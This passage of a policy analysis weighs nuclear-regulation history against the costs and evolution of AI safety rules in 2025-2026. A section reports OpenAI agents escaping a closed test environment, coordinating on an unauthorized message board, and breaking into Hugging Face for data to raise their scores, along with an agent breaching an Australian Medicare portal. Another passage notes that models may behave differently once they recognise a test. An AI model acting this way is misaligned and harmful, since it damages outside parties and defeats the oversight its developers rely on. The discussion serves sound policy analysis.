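AI models are also replaced quickly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had released its new Fable 5 by June 2026, and by mid-November its successor, Fable 5.2, had been included in a test described on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A regulator who finds a weakness can often write the requirement for the next model and wait a few months. The NRC didn't have that option after the Browns Ferry fire, because the existing plants were going to run for decades. A developer that runs a model on its own servers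 can also fix every copy at once, whereas EDF had to replace faulty reactor lids plant by plant. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

A change of rules in the middle of training could still be expensive. If a government banned certain biological data halfway through a $500 million training run, and the developer had to start again, the developer would lose $250 million, much as a builder loses money by tearing out finished concrete. A rule requiring better filters on the model's answers would cost far less, because engineers can add filters after training.

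On June 12, 2026, after Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the only way to comply was to disable both models for all customers. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but the government's letter gave no details. The government had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before launch. The controls ended on June 30 (*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*, 2026), and the Commerce Department never explained them (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026). Like a utility with only a construction permit, Anthropic had spent the money to build its models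 without being sure it would be allowed to operate them. But the suspension lasted 18 days, while reactor owners spent years on rework after Three Mile Island.

### A cost per model

Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same whether a thousand people will use it or a hundred million. The nearest nuclear equivalent is design approval. NuScale, which develops small reactors, spent over $500 million getting one design certified, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026). Thicker walls or extra cables, by contrast, add to the cost of every plant.

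Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. Suppose a law requires $20 million of tests for each new frontier model, and every developer releases one such model a year. The table uses 2025 accounts compiled by Epoch AI. The figures for two Chinese developers covered only part of the year, nine months for MiniMax and six for Z.ai, so they are scaled up to a full year.

| Developer | Revenue | Research computing | Tests as share of revenue | Tests as share of research computing |
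|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4,500 million | $4,100 million | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax | $71 million | $189 million | 28% | 11% |
| Z.ai | $54 million | $366 million | 37% | 5% |

As a share of revenue, the burden on the two smaller firms is more than 60 times as heavy. A firm in their position might release fewer models, keep them just below the legal threshold or sell them in another country. Excessive AI rules would then first cause a shortage of new competitors, while the largest developers kept operating and prices hardly changed. The large developers might welcome this, as Devanney suspects NRC licence holders do.

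### A $20 million test against a three-month delay

Training a frontier model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which also gives projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, also puts the most expensive runs in the hundreds of millions, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. A $20 million test would add 4 percent to the cost of a $500 million run. But the final run is only part of what a developer spends on computing for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The same test would add 0.4 percent to the $5 billion total.

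A three-month delay ties up that money. At 7 percent interest, this costs about $9 million on the training run alone, or $88 million on the full $5 billion. Lost sales would probably cost much more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) and OpenAI's was $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Suppose that holding back a new model for one quarter costs its developer a tenth of that quarter's revenue, and that half of the lost revenue would have been profit.

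| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Sales lost to the delay | $1.7 billion | $1 billion |
| Profit lost to the delay | $850 million | $500 million |
| Delay that costs as much as the $20 million test | about 2 days | about 4 days |

The one-tenth is a moderate guess. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion that quarter and OpenAI's by roughly $3.3 billion, so the assumed loss is about a third of the growth. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's growth to new models, but also to lower prices and to agents that automate customers' work. Even if the delay cost Anthropic only 1 percent of its revenue, the loss would be $85 million, four times the price of the test.

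For reactors, too, delays in review cost more than licensing fees. Pielke puts NRC fees for a combined licence at $50 million to $100 million before construction. The $700 million estimate for an extra year of review on a $10 billion reactor is too high, but even a fraction of it would be comparable to those fees.

During a delay, a reactor's owner pays interest on a plant that has no other use, whereas an AI developer can keep selling its older models and use the same chips to train the next one. But a delayed model becomes outdated, while electricity is as useful next year as this year. In October 2026, the best downloadable model trailed the closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A developer of closed models that waited three months while everyone else continued would lose nearly half of that lead.

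If a delay applies to only one company, its customers go to a rival, so the company loses a lot and the public loses little. If it applies to every company, none gains on another, but everybody gets the improvement three months late. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models compared less well with competitors'.

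Anthropic's accounts don't separate the effect of the June suspension from other influences on revenue. Revenue grew by about 144 percent in the quarter that included the suspension and by 47 percent in the next one, when both models were back.

Long delays could threaten the developers' finances, as they did the utilities'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That is over $100 billion a year, more than its current run-rate revenue. Like a utility in 1973, Anthropic has committed to capacity for demand it expects but doesn't yet have. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so a wait of three months would not ruin it, but a wait of several years might.

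### Substitutes that escape the rules

Gas plants undercut reactors partly because they escaped most of the rules that reactors had to follow. Pielke mentions that they face no federal equivalent of nuclear backfits or quality-assurance rules. AI customers can also turn to less regulated alternatives, and they can switch within days rather than the years it takes to build a power plant. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* cites a June 2026 survey by the bank UBS in which 60 percent of companies were holding down their AI spending, and some work was moving to open or Chinese models. These companies were reacting to prices, but a rule that made leading models more expensive or less useful would push them in the same direction.

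Replacing a reactor with a gas plant removes the risk of a meltdown, but a downloadable AI model may have much the same dangerous abilities as the model it replaces, and its users can strip out the safeguards. In that respect it is closer to the coal plants that utilities ran instead of reactors, and a rule that drives customers towards such models can leave the public worse off.

### Why safety spending should probably grow

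Suppose AI use triples in a year, and each serious misuse does twice as much damage because the models are more capable. If the chance of misuse per user stays the same, the expected harm grows sixfold. Safety spending could also grow sixfold and remain as good a value, provided each extra dollar prevents as much harm as before.

Komanoff argued that reactors need to be safer as their number grows. Similarly, a precaution for an AI model can become worthwhile because more people use the model, even if nobody becomes more fearful, but one test covers every copy of a model, unlike with reactors. For example, a $20 million test that prevents an average of $1 of harm per user isn't worth running for 5 million users, because it prevents only $5 million of harm, but it is worth running for 100 million users, because it prevents $100 million.

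The computing power used for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's total spending on computing is quadrupling each year, so even a safety budget that doubled each year would halve each year as a share of that spending.

More capable models don't necessarily cause more harm. Polls by Epoch AI and the survey company Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced cyber incidents. Polls three months apart would miss a rare catastrophe, but the result is evidence against assuming that everyday harm rises with capability.

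A better sign of a ratchet would be a rising cost of approving a model of *fixed* ability. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Once dozens of free models can do what only frontier models could do two years earlier, a regulator learns very little from another full round of frontier tests on a similar model. If the cost of approving such models kept rising anyway, that would look a lot like nuclear regulation in the 1970s. The exception is an ability that becomes more dangerous when more people have it, such as help with building a biological weapon.

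### Whether AI could do the paperwork

AI may itself make compliance cheaper. Dave and colleagues, who work at two US national laboratories, modelled how it could speed up the licensing of a new reactor design. NRC reviewers send the applicant formal questions, and each round typically takes 60 to 90 days. They assumed 4,000 questions, each requiring an average of 89 hours of work at $250 an hour, for a total of $89 million.

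| Who handles the questions | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| People only | $89 million | 42 months |
| Each side uses its own AI tools | $54–74 million | 21 months |
| AI agents on both sides exchange questions through a shared system, and people approve the important steps | $21–44 million | 15 months |

The savings depend on how much of the work AI can take over, and Dave and colleagues chose those fractions themselves, guided by studies of productivity in other jobs. For complex engineering questions, which make up most of the cost, their middle scenario assumes that AI does 72 percent of the work with the shared system, but only 40 percent of the work that stays inside each organization without it. By rough arithmetic, that difference in assumed ability accounts for more than half of the cost gap on those questions. They therefore go too far when they attribute the shared system's advantage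 to its structure and not to more capable AI.

The demonstration was a mock review of monitoring software for a test facility. The agents settled one set of technical questions in under two minutes. In another exchange, the regulator's agent found that the applicant's validation reports were incomplete and drafted a formal question for a human to approve. These results are encouraging, but they come from one invented case. Human review also still limits speed in the model, since experts can check only three of the most novel questions a day and need 84 days to finish them.

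AI developers could use similar tools to draft test reports, answer regulators and update a safety case whenever a model changes. Most of the benefit would come from shortening delays. In the earlier example, halving the cost of the test would save Anthropic $10 million, while halving the three-month wait would save about $425 million.

The savings might not last. If a regulator requires whatever developers can afford, as Devanney says the NRC does, it will demand more documents when they become cheaper to produce. Guerra and Khlaaf object to machine-written licensing documents because engineers come to understand a plant by writing its safety argument, and the same objection applies to AI developers. AI developers also have a further problem, because if a model helps write the evidence for its own safety, a flaw in the model may also be a flaw in the evidence.

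### Arguing from one history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover early attempts to control a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. The review does not cover how safety rules affected construction costs. This may partly reflect how Hatz searched, since the sample search terms include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but nothing about cost. The works on domestic regulation recommend nuclear practices such as strong outside oversight, reporting of accidents and near misses, and requiring developers to show that risks are below set limits. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic, though it is easier to be optimistic about regulation when its costs are left out.

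Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that an analogy between very different technologies can still be useful. It can supply concepts, help people conceive of ambitious proposals, and help them avoid policies that failed. People can also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

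A warning from nuclear history is useful only if it identifies what went wrong. Suppose a legislator believes that strict rules made reactors expensive, and therefore weakens the testing of AI models. If reactor costs actually rose because rules changed after construction had begun, the legislator has given up safety and may still get the cost increase, because weak rules can change mid-project too. Identifying the cause is difficult because, as Hatz notes, there was only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with different policies.

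Writers can also use the same history to support whatever view they already hold. Robinson uses it to argue for government regulation and Andreessen to argue against it. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, concludes from it that AI companies can regulate themselves, as the nuclear industry did. All three have some basis in fact, since the history includes the NRC, rising costs and the utilities' own inspection institute.

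Comparing several industries is a partial remedy, and some of the works in Hatz's review compare nuclear power with aviation, medicines and finance. Commercial aviation kept growing under strict safety rules. Aircraft makers build the same approved design hundreds of times, which is much more like copying an AI model than building a reactor. But an airliner's maker can spread the cost of approval over decades of sales, while a frontier model's developer may have only a few months.

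## What AI rules have cost and how they have changed so far

Before August 2025, frontier AI developers had few binding safety duties anywhere. Governments have since added several, but they have also weakened, postponed or withdrawn others, so the record does not yet look like steady tightening.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act sorts general-purpose models into tiers by the amount of computation used to train them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Above 10^23 arithmetic operations, a developer must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25, it must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. The European AI Office can put a smaller model in the stricter tier if it thinks the model poses a systemic risk.

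These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though models already on the market have two more years to comply. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which nearly 1,000 people and organizations helped draft, according to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The code calls for outside evaluation unless a model resembles one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified experts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

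Three American states have passed very similar laws covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. The laws also require developers to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)).

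| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Time allowed if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Audit by an outside firm | Optional | Optional | Required |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). New York can fine a developer $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). European fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, which had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025, the maximum would have been $135 million.

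None of the three states requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Small firms also avoid much of the fixed cost because of the $500 million revenue threshold. MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers for which a $20 million test would be such a burden, earn far less than that. In New York, a smaller developer with a model above the computing threshold must still publish reports on it and disclose incidents.

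Congress has passed no comparable law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and in November 2026 New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce that state's law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that federal challenges could still succeed. An order in June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to models for testing before release, but didn't require it. Five developers have agreements for such testing: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

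### Forecasts of what compliance would cost

The best-known dispute over the cost of the EU's AI Act concerned "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than frontier models. In 2021 the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated for the European Commission that compliance would add about 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system. The same year the Center for Data Innovation, whose parent think tank takes money from technology companies, forecast that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent.

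The Brussels researchers objected that people were applying their 17 percent figure to all AI spending. It was meant only for high-risk systems at firms that were not already doing any of the required work. If a tenth of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, an extra 17 percent on those systems adds 1.7 percent to the total.

The share of systems that count as high-risk therefore matters as much as the cost of each one. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent to qualify. In a 2022 survey of 113 European start-ups by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, about a third thought their systems would qualify, a share that would raise the added cost to nearly 6 percent. About 16 percent were considering leaving Europe or giving up AI development. The start-ups were guessing about an unfinished law they had reason to oppose, so the survey is better evidence of their worry than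 of the law's cost.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a more relevant estimate for frontier models. The Future Society, a nonprofit that was urging stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, then the most demanding version under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for three months, paid at San Francisco rates, plus outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. It compared the total cost with the investment needed to build a model. The euro totals below are sums of its separate items.

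| Computation used in training | Investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The share falls largely because The Future Society assumed that each tenfold increase in computation would make chips and energy cost ten times as much, while staff would need only a third more time to evaluate a model. If testing gets much harder as models become more capable, the share could stay level or rise.

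The investment figures also include the cost of chips, which a developer will reuse for later models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. If training cost €50 million, the same compliance bill would be about 2 percent of that, nearly five times the share in the table.

The Future Society left testing that developers already did out of its estimate, which is the right choice for isolating the effect of a law. It also left out delay, which could cost far more than a test (see the previous section). Still, even if compliance for the largest model cost ten times the estimate, it would be about €14 million, or roughly 3 percent of a $500 million training run.

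Developers' behaviour is weak evidence that the rules' costs are modest. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, judged a draft of the European code mostly feasible for big companies even at its most demanding (Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). OpenAI supported all three state laws. A large company might also support an expensive law if it expected the law to hurt smaller rivals more, but the revenue threshold makes that motive less likely here.

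The most expensive American intervention so far was probably the export directive that took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days in June 2026. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about $11.6 billion. At the rate of lost profit assumed for a delayed model in the previous section, the suspension would have cost Anthropic around $115 million, about 70 times the Future Society's estimate for complying with a demanding safety law.

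### Which rules became stricter

American legislators began with a much stricter proposal than anything they later passed. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors every year. It would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, fines could have reached 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and then $150 million, compared with $1 million under the law California eventually adopted.

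The bills that followed California's vetoed SB 1047 lost requirements before they passed. California legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it. New York legislators removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act, along with whistleblower protections. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a general shift after the veto from developer liability towards disclosure requirements. CSIS found that the most demanding proposals had failed, while those closest to existing industry practice had become law.

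| Date | Change | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revoked President Biden's order, which had required reports on the largest models | Loosened |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models began to apply | Tightened |
| December 2025 | Trump ordered legal challenges to state AI laws | Loosening attempted |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 took effect | Tightened |
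| June 2026 | The US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | Tightened, then reversed |
| Mid-2026 | Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits | Tightened from 2027 |
| July 2026 | The EU's Digital Omnibus came into force | Mostly delayed |
| September 2026 | California passed two laws on AI auditing | Tightened, partly from 2029 |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Tightened |

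The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, is the clearest case of a government postponing its own rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for some products to August 2, 2028. Most of the costs that economists disputed in 2021 have therefore not occurred yet. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, and that ban began to apply in December 2026.

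Even a delay can waste money if it comes late. The first high-risk duties were due on August 2, 2026, and the amendment delaying them took effect on July 27, six days earlier. Companies had known about the proposal since the previous November, but a cautious company would have paid for compliance anyway.

In September, California enacted two laws on independent AI auditing, an issue it had left out of SB 53. One sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems. The other creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing.

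Most of the loosening in the table affected ordinary high-risk systems or came from the White House. Among state laws on frontier models, each new state's law has so far been stricter than the last. Two features of these laws could make them stricter still without anyone deciding to tighten them.

A developer will probably run a single compliance system for the whole country. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. If three states each allow 15 days to report an incident and one cuts this to three days, the developer will report within three days everywhere. If another state then extends its limit to 30 days, nothing changes for the developer. The effective rule tightens whenever any state goes beyond the rest, but loosens only when the strictest state relaxes its rule. A federal law that overrode the states would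 end this, which is one reason companies want one.

The other is the fixed computing threshold. The Future Society counted two commercial models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2023. By May 2026 there were about 18, according to CSIS, which used estimates from Epoch AI. Both counts are probably low, because developers often keep secret how much computing they used. Because the threshold had stayed the same, the EU's strictest duties covered several times as many models as before, including some well behind the frontier. Critics of SB 1047 had warned of this. The Commission can adjust the threshold, so officials could easily undo this kind of tightening.

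### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both set to refuse cyberattacks less often than usual. The models got out of a closed test environment onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get data that would raise their scores. The evaluation group METR, which investigated in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

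In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Several policy researchers called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute argued that governments could not rely on tests just before a commercial release, since the attack came from models under internal testing. Khlaaf disagreed with accounts of models "going rogue", arguing that they had carried out a task OpenAI gave them, with a badly designed reward and a test environment whose limits few people understood. If Khlaaf is right, a fairly narrow requirement for secure test environments would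 deal with much of the problem, much as separating cables dealt with the weakness at Browns Ferry. Following Wildeford's argument would mean continuing oversight of everything a company builds.

Existing laws covered these incidents poorly. The EU's Act largely exempts research and testing before release, so it was unclear whether it applied to the Hugging Face break-in. The state laws focus on extreme harm. In New York, for example, a developer must report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury, but a data breach that hurts nobody might not count.

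### Whether 2026 was AI's Three Mile Island

The response to the break-ins has been less drastic than the NRC's response to Three Mile Island, when it halted licensing and imposed new equipment rules. By late September, the main binding measures were California's two auditing laws. Legislators had introduced both in early 2025, long before any agent attacked Hugging Face, though the break-ins may have helped them pass.

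In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The new bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the size of the developer (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

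A better sign that the incidents mattered is the return of proposals to require a "kill switch", a way for developers to shut a model down. CSIS, whose comparison ends in June, found that the idea had lost support after SB 1047 and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained it. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Ted Lieu filed a bill for a federal kill switch but could not find enough support to pass it. In September, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said the state could require one too (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

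Also in September, Senate negotiators drafted the proposal closest to nuclear licensing. The bill would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The cost of letting officials block models would depend mostly on how quickly they had to decide and what evidence they needed.

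On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. Companies would also have to notify any organization whose security their models had breached, a requirement that would have applied to Hugging Face and the Australian government. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to pass similar laws that Congress can later adopt, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

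Lehane wrote that the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support some bills it had previously declined to endorse. That may be sincere, but the position also suits the company. OpenAI already does much of what it wants the law to require, so a mandate would cost it little and would bind competitors that do less. A single national standard would also be simpler than many state ones. OpenAI had just broken into someone else's systems, and California would sue it in November, so it had good reason to look cooperative. Lehane did ask Congress to leave alone start-ups and researchers far from the frontier, which makes it harder to read the proposal as an attempt to keep out small competitors.

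Like the utilities after Three Mile Island, OpenAI favoured some self-policing, proposing that developers agree on standards for monitoring their models without waiting for a law. It has also paused training twice since July, according to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026). If such pauses last, the incidents could slow development even though governments have required very little, and that delay would not be a cost of regulation.

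It is too early to conclude that the incidents will have little effect on the law. The NRC took five years to issue detailed fire rules after Browns Ferry, even though it already had the authority to write them. No federal agency has equivalent authority over AI models.

### The complaint that governments are too slow

Many people who follow AI policy worry that rules will lag behind the technology rather than ratchet up. According to Parekh's summary, a September 2026 New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between a technology and the policies meant to govern it. Dozens of safety bills were stuck in Congress, the chairman of the responsible House committee did not expect a vote before 2027, and Trump called the risks a "hoax".

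The agencies overseeing AI are tiny. The European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and the Commission appointed the AI Act's scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026. New York's AI office made its first full-time hire in September, little more than three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect. An agency that small can't carry out anything like the NRC's inspections. But if a law made developers wait for its approval, it could still cause long delays, as the AEC did when its licensing caseload grew much faster than its staff.

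European officials face the same conflict. In early September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gathered senior officials to discuss AI. They considered tougher rules but worried about the economic cost if no other government followed, and reached no conclusion.

Weak rules might be less of a problem if developers were taking enough care on their own. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. It is fairly easy to check whether a company has published such tests, though one might discount the institute's grades because it wants much stricter regulation. A law requiring these tests would impose a real cost on the other four companies, but probably a worthwhile one.

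Some who are wary of regulation accept the current laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. When the law requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, their obligations change whenever they revise the framework, so outdated requirements are less likely to persist. However, developers can choose undemanding commitments.

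### What so short a record can show

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and the EU's duties for general-purpose models for sixteen. The laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. Governments have loosened AI rules as well as added them, repealing one set of US federal duties and postponing a large part of Europe's. It is too early to tell whether the compliance cost per model is rising, because that requires comparing actual costs for several generations of models under the same law.

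The AI industry has grown rapidly in the first years of regulation, but that is weak evidence that the rules will stay affordable. American reactor orders were still rising two years after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, but collapsed soon afterwards.

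## Setting, changing and removing AI safety requirements

Most AI safety requirements are so new that governments can still decide how to add to them and how to drop those that stop being useful. Nuclear regulators mostly faced these questions after costs had risen. Their attempts to fix the problem are the best evidence on what might work for AI, though several came too late to prove much.

### Deciding when a model is safe enough

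Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has nine numerical safety targets, each with two levels. A new plant should at least meet the upper level. Once it reaches the lower one, inspectors stop pressing for improvements. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, explains how officials derived the lower level for the radiation that a plant's neighbours receive in normal operation. They assumed that people broadly accept a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, and that a dose of one sievert (100 rem) carries a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer:

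0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

The lower level is a stopping point only for inspectors. By law the operator must still reduce the risk further if that is reasonably practicable. In 2006 the regulator also lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen below what the old targets required, although its estimates of the risk from radiation had hardly changed.

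Such low targets can make developers spend heavily for almost no safety benefit. During the British review of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the developer added expensive ventilation filters that cut emissions by the equivalent of a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this refers to the public limit of 1 millisievert, the filters lowered each exposed person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 200 million. If a life is valued at roughly £2 million, close to the British Treasury's figure, that reduction is worth a penny per person per year.

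Fingleton wanted the government to direct regulators to treat risks below the lower level as low enough, unless there were strong reasons not to. The UK government chose a milder approach in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), in which an expert panel would clarify the terms and regulators would revise their guidance by December 2026.

In June 2026, when the US government was restricting new models, AI developers had no defined safety level to aim for. *What Should Be Done*, an essay from that month by a former White House staff member who was about to join OpenAI, claimed that not even the administration knew what a developer had to show before releasing a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. It predicted that officials would therefore refuse every request to release one. OpenAI apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies because the government asked it to. The essay's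 prediction was too strong, since the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, but developers still didn't know what they would have to show for the next model.

A stopping rule for AI could be based on a test result. Suppose a law lets a developer release a model once expert testers have made 3,000 independent attempts to get usable instructions for a biological weapon and all have failed. By the same statistics as for meltdowns, we could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 attempt in 1,000 would succeed. But if users then made 100,000 similar attempts, up to 100 might succeed. The threshold therefore has to depend on how many people will use the model.

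Developers also have a reason to train their models to pass a fixed test, and a model that recognizes the test may behave differently afterwards. The test is too weak if models that passed it keep causing the harm it was supposed to detect. But a regulator that raises the pass mark whenever developers improve, with no new evidence of danger, is repeating the British mistake of 2006.

### Testing a requirement before adding it

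American regulators had a backfit rule throughout the worst of the cost escalation. The AEC adopted it in 1970, but plant owners complained that it was ineffective, according to Travers (1998) in *Applicability of Plant-Specific Backfit Requirements to Plants Undergoing Decommissioning*. The NRC issued a policy statement in 1983 and a stricter rule in 1985, the first to require that a backfit's benefits justify its costs.

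The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the 1985 rule in court and won in 1987. ELR's legal summary, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, explains that the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and doesn't let it consider cost when setting that standard. The 1985 rule had left this unclear. In 1988, the NRC issued a new version that separated requirements needed for adequate protection from those that go beyond it. The court upheld that version the following year, in a case ELR also summarizes.

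Since then, the NRC has had to show that a backfit would substantially increase protection and that this justifies its direct and indirect costs. There are three exceptions:

- The plant doesn't comply with its licence or an existing rule.
- The change is necessary for adequate protection.
- The NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate protection.

The third exception is the broadest because it lets the NRC raise the minimum standard without a cost test. Even then, according to the rule's text in the online Code of Federal Regulations, operators can ordinarily choose how to comply, and the NRC may consider cost if it has to prescribe a method.

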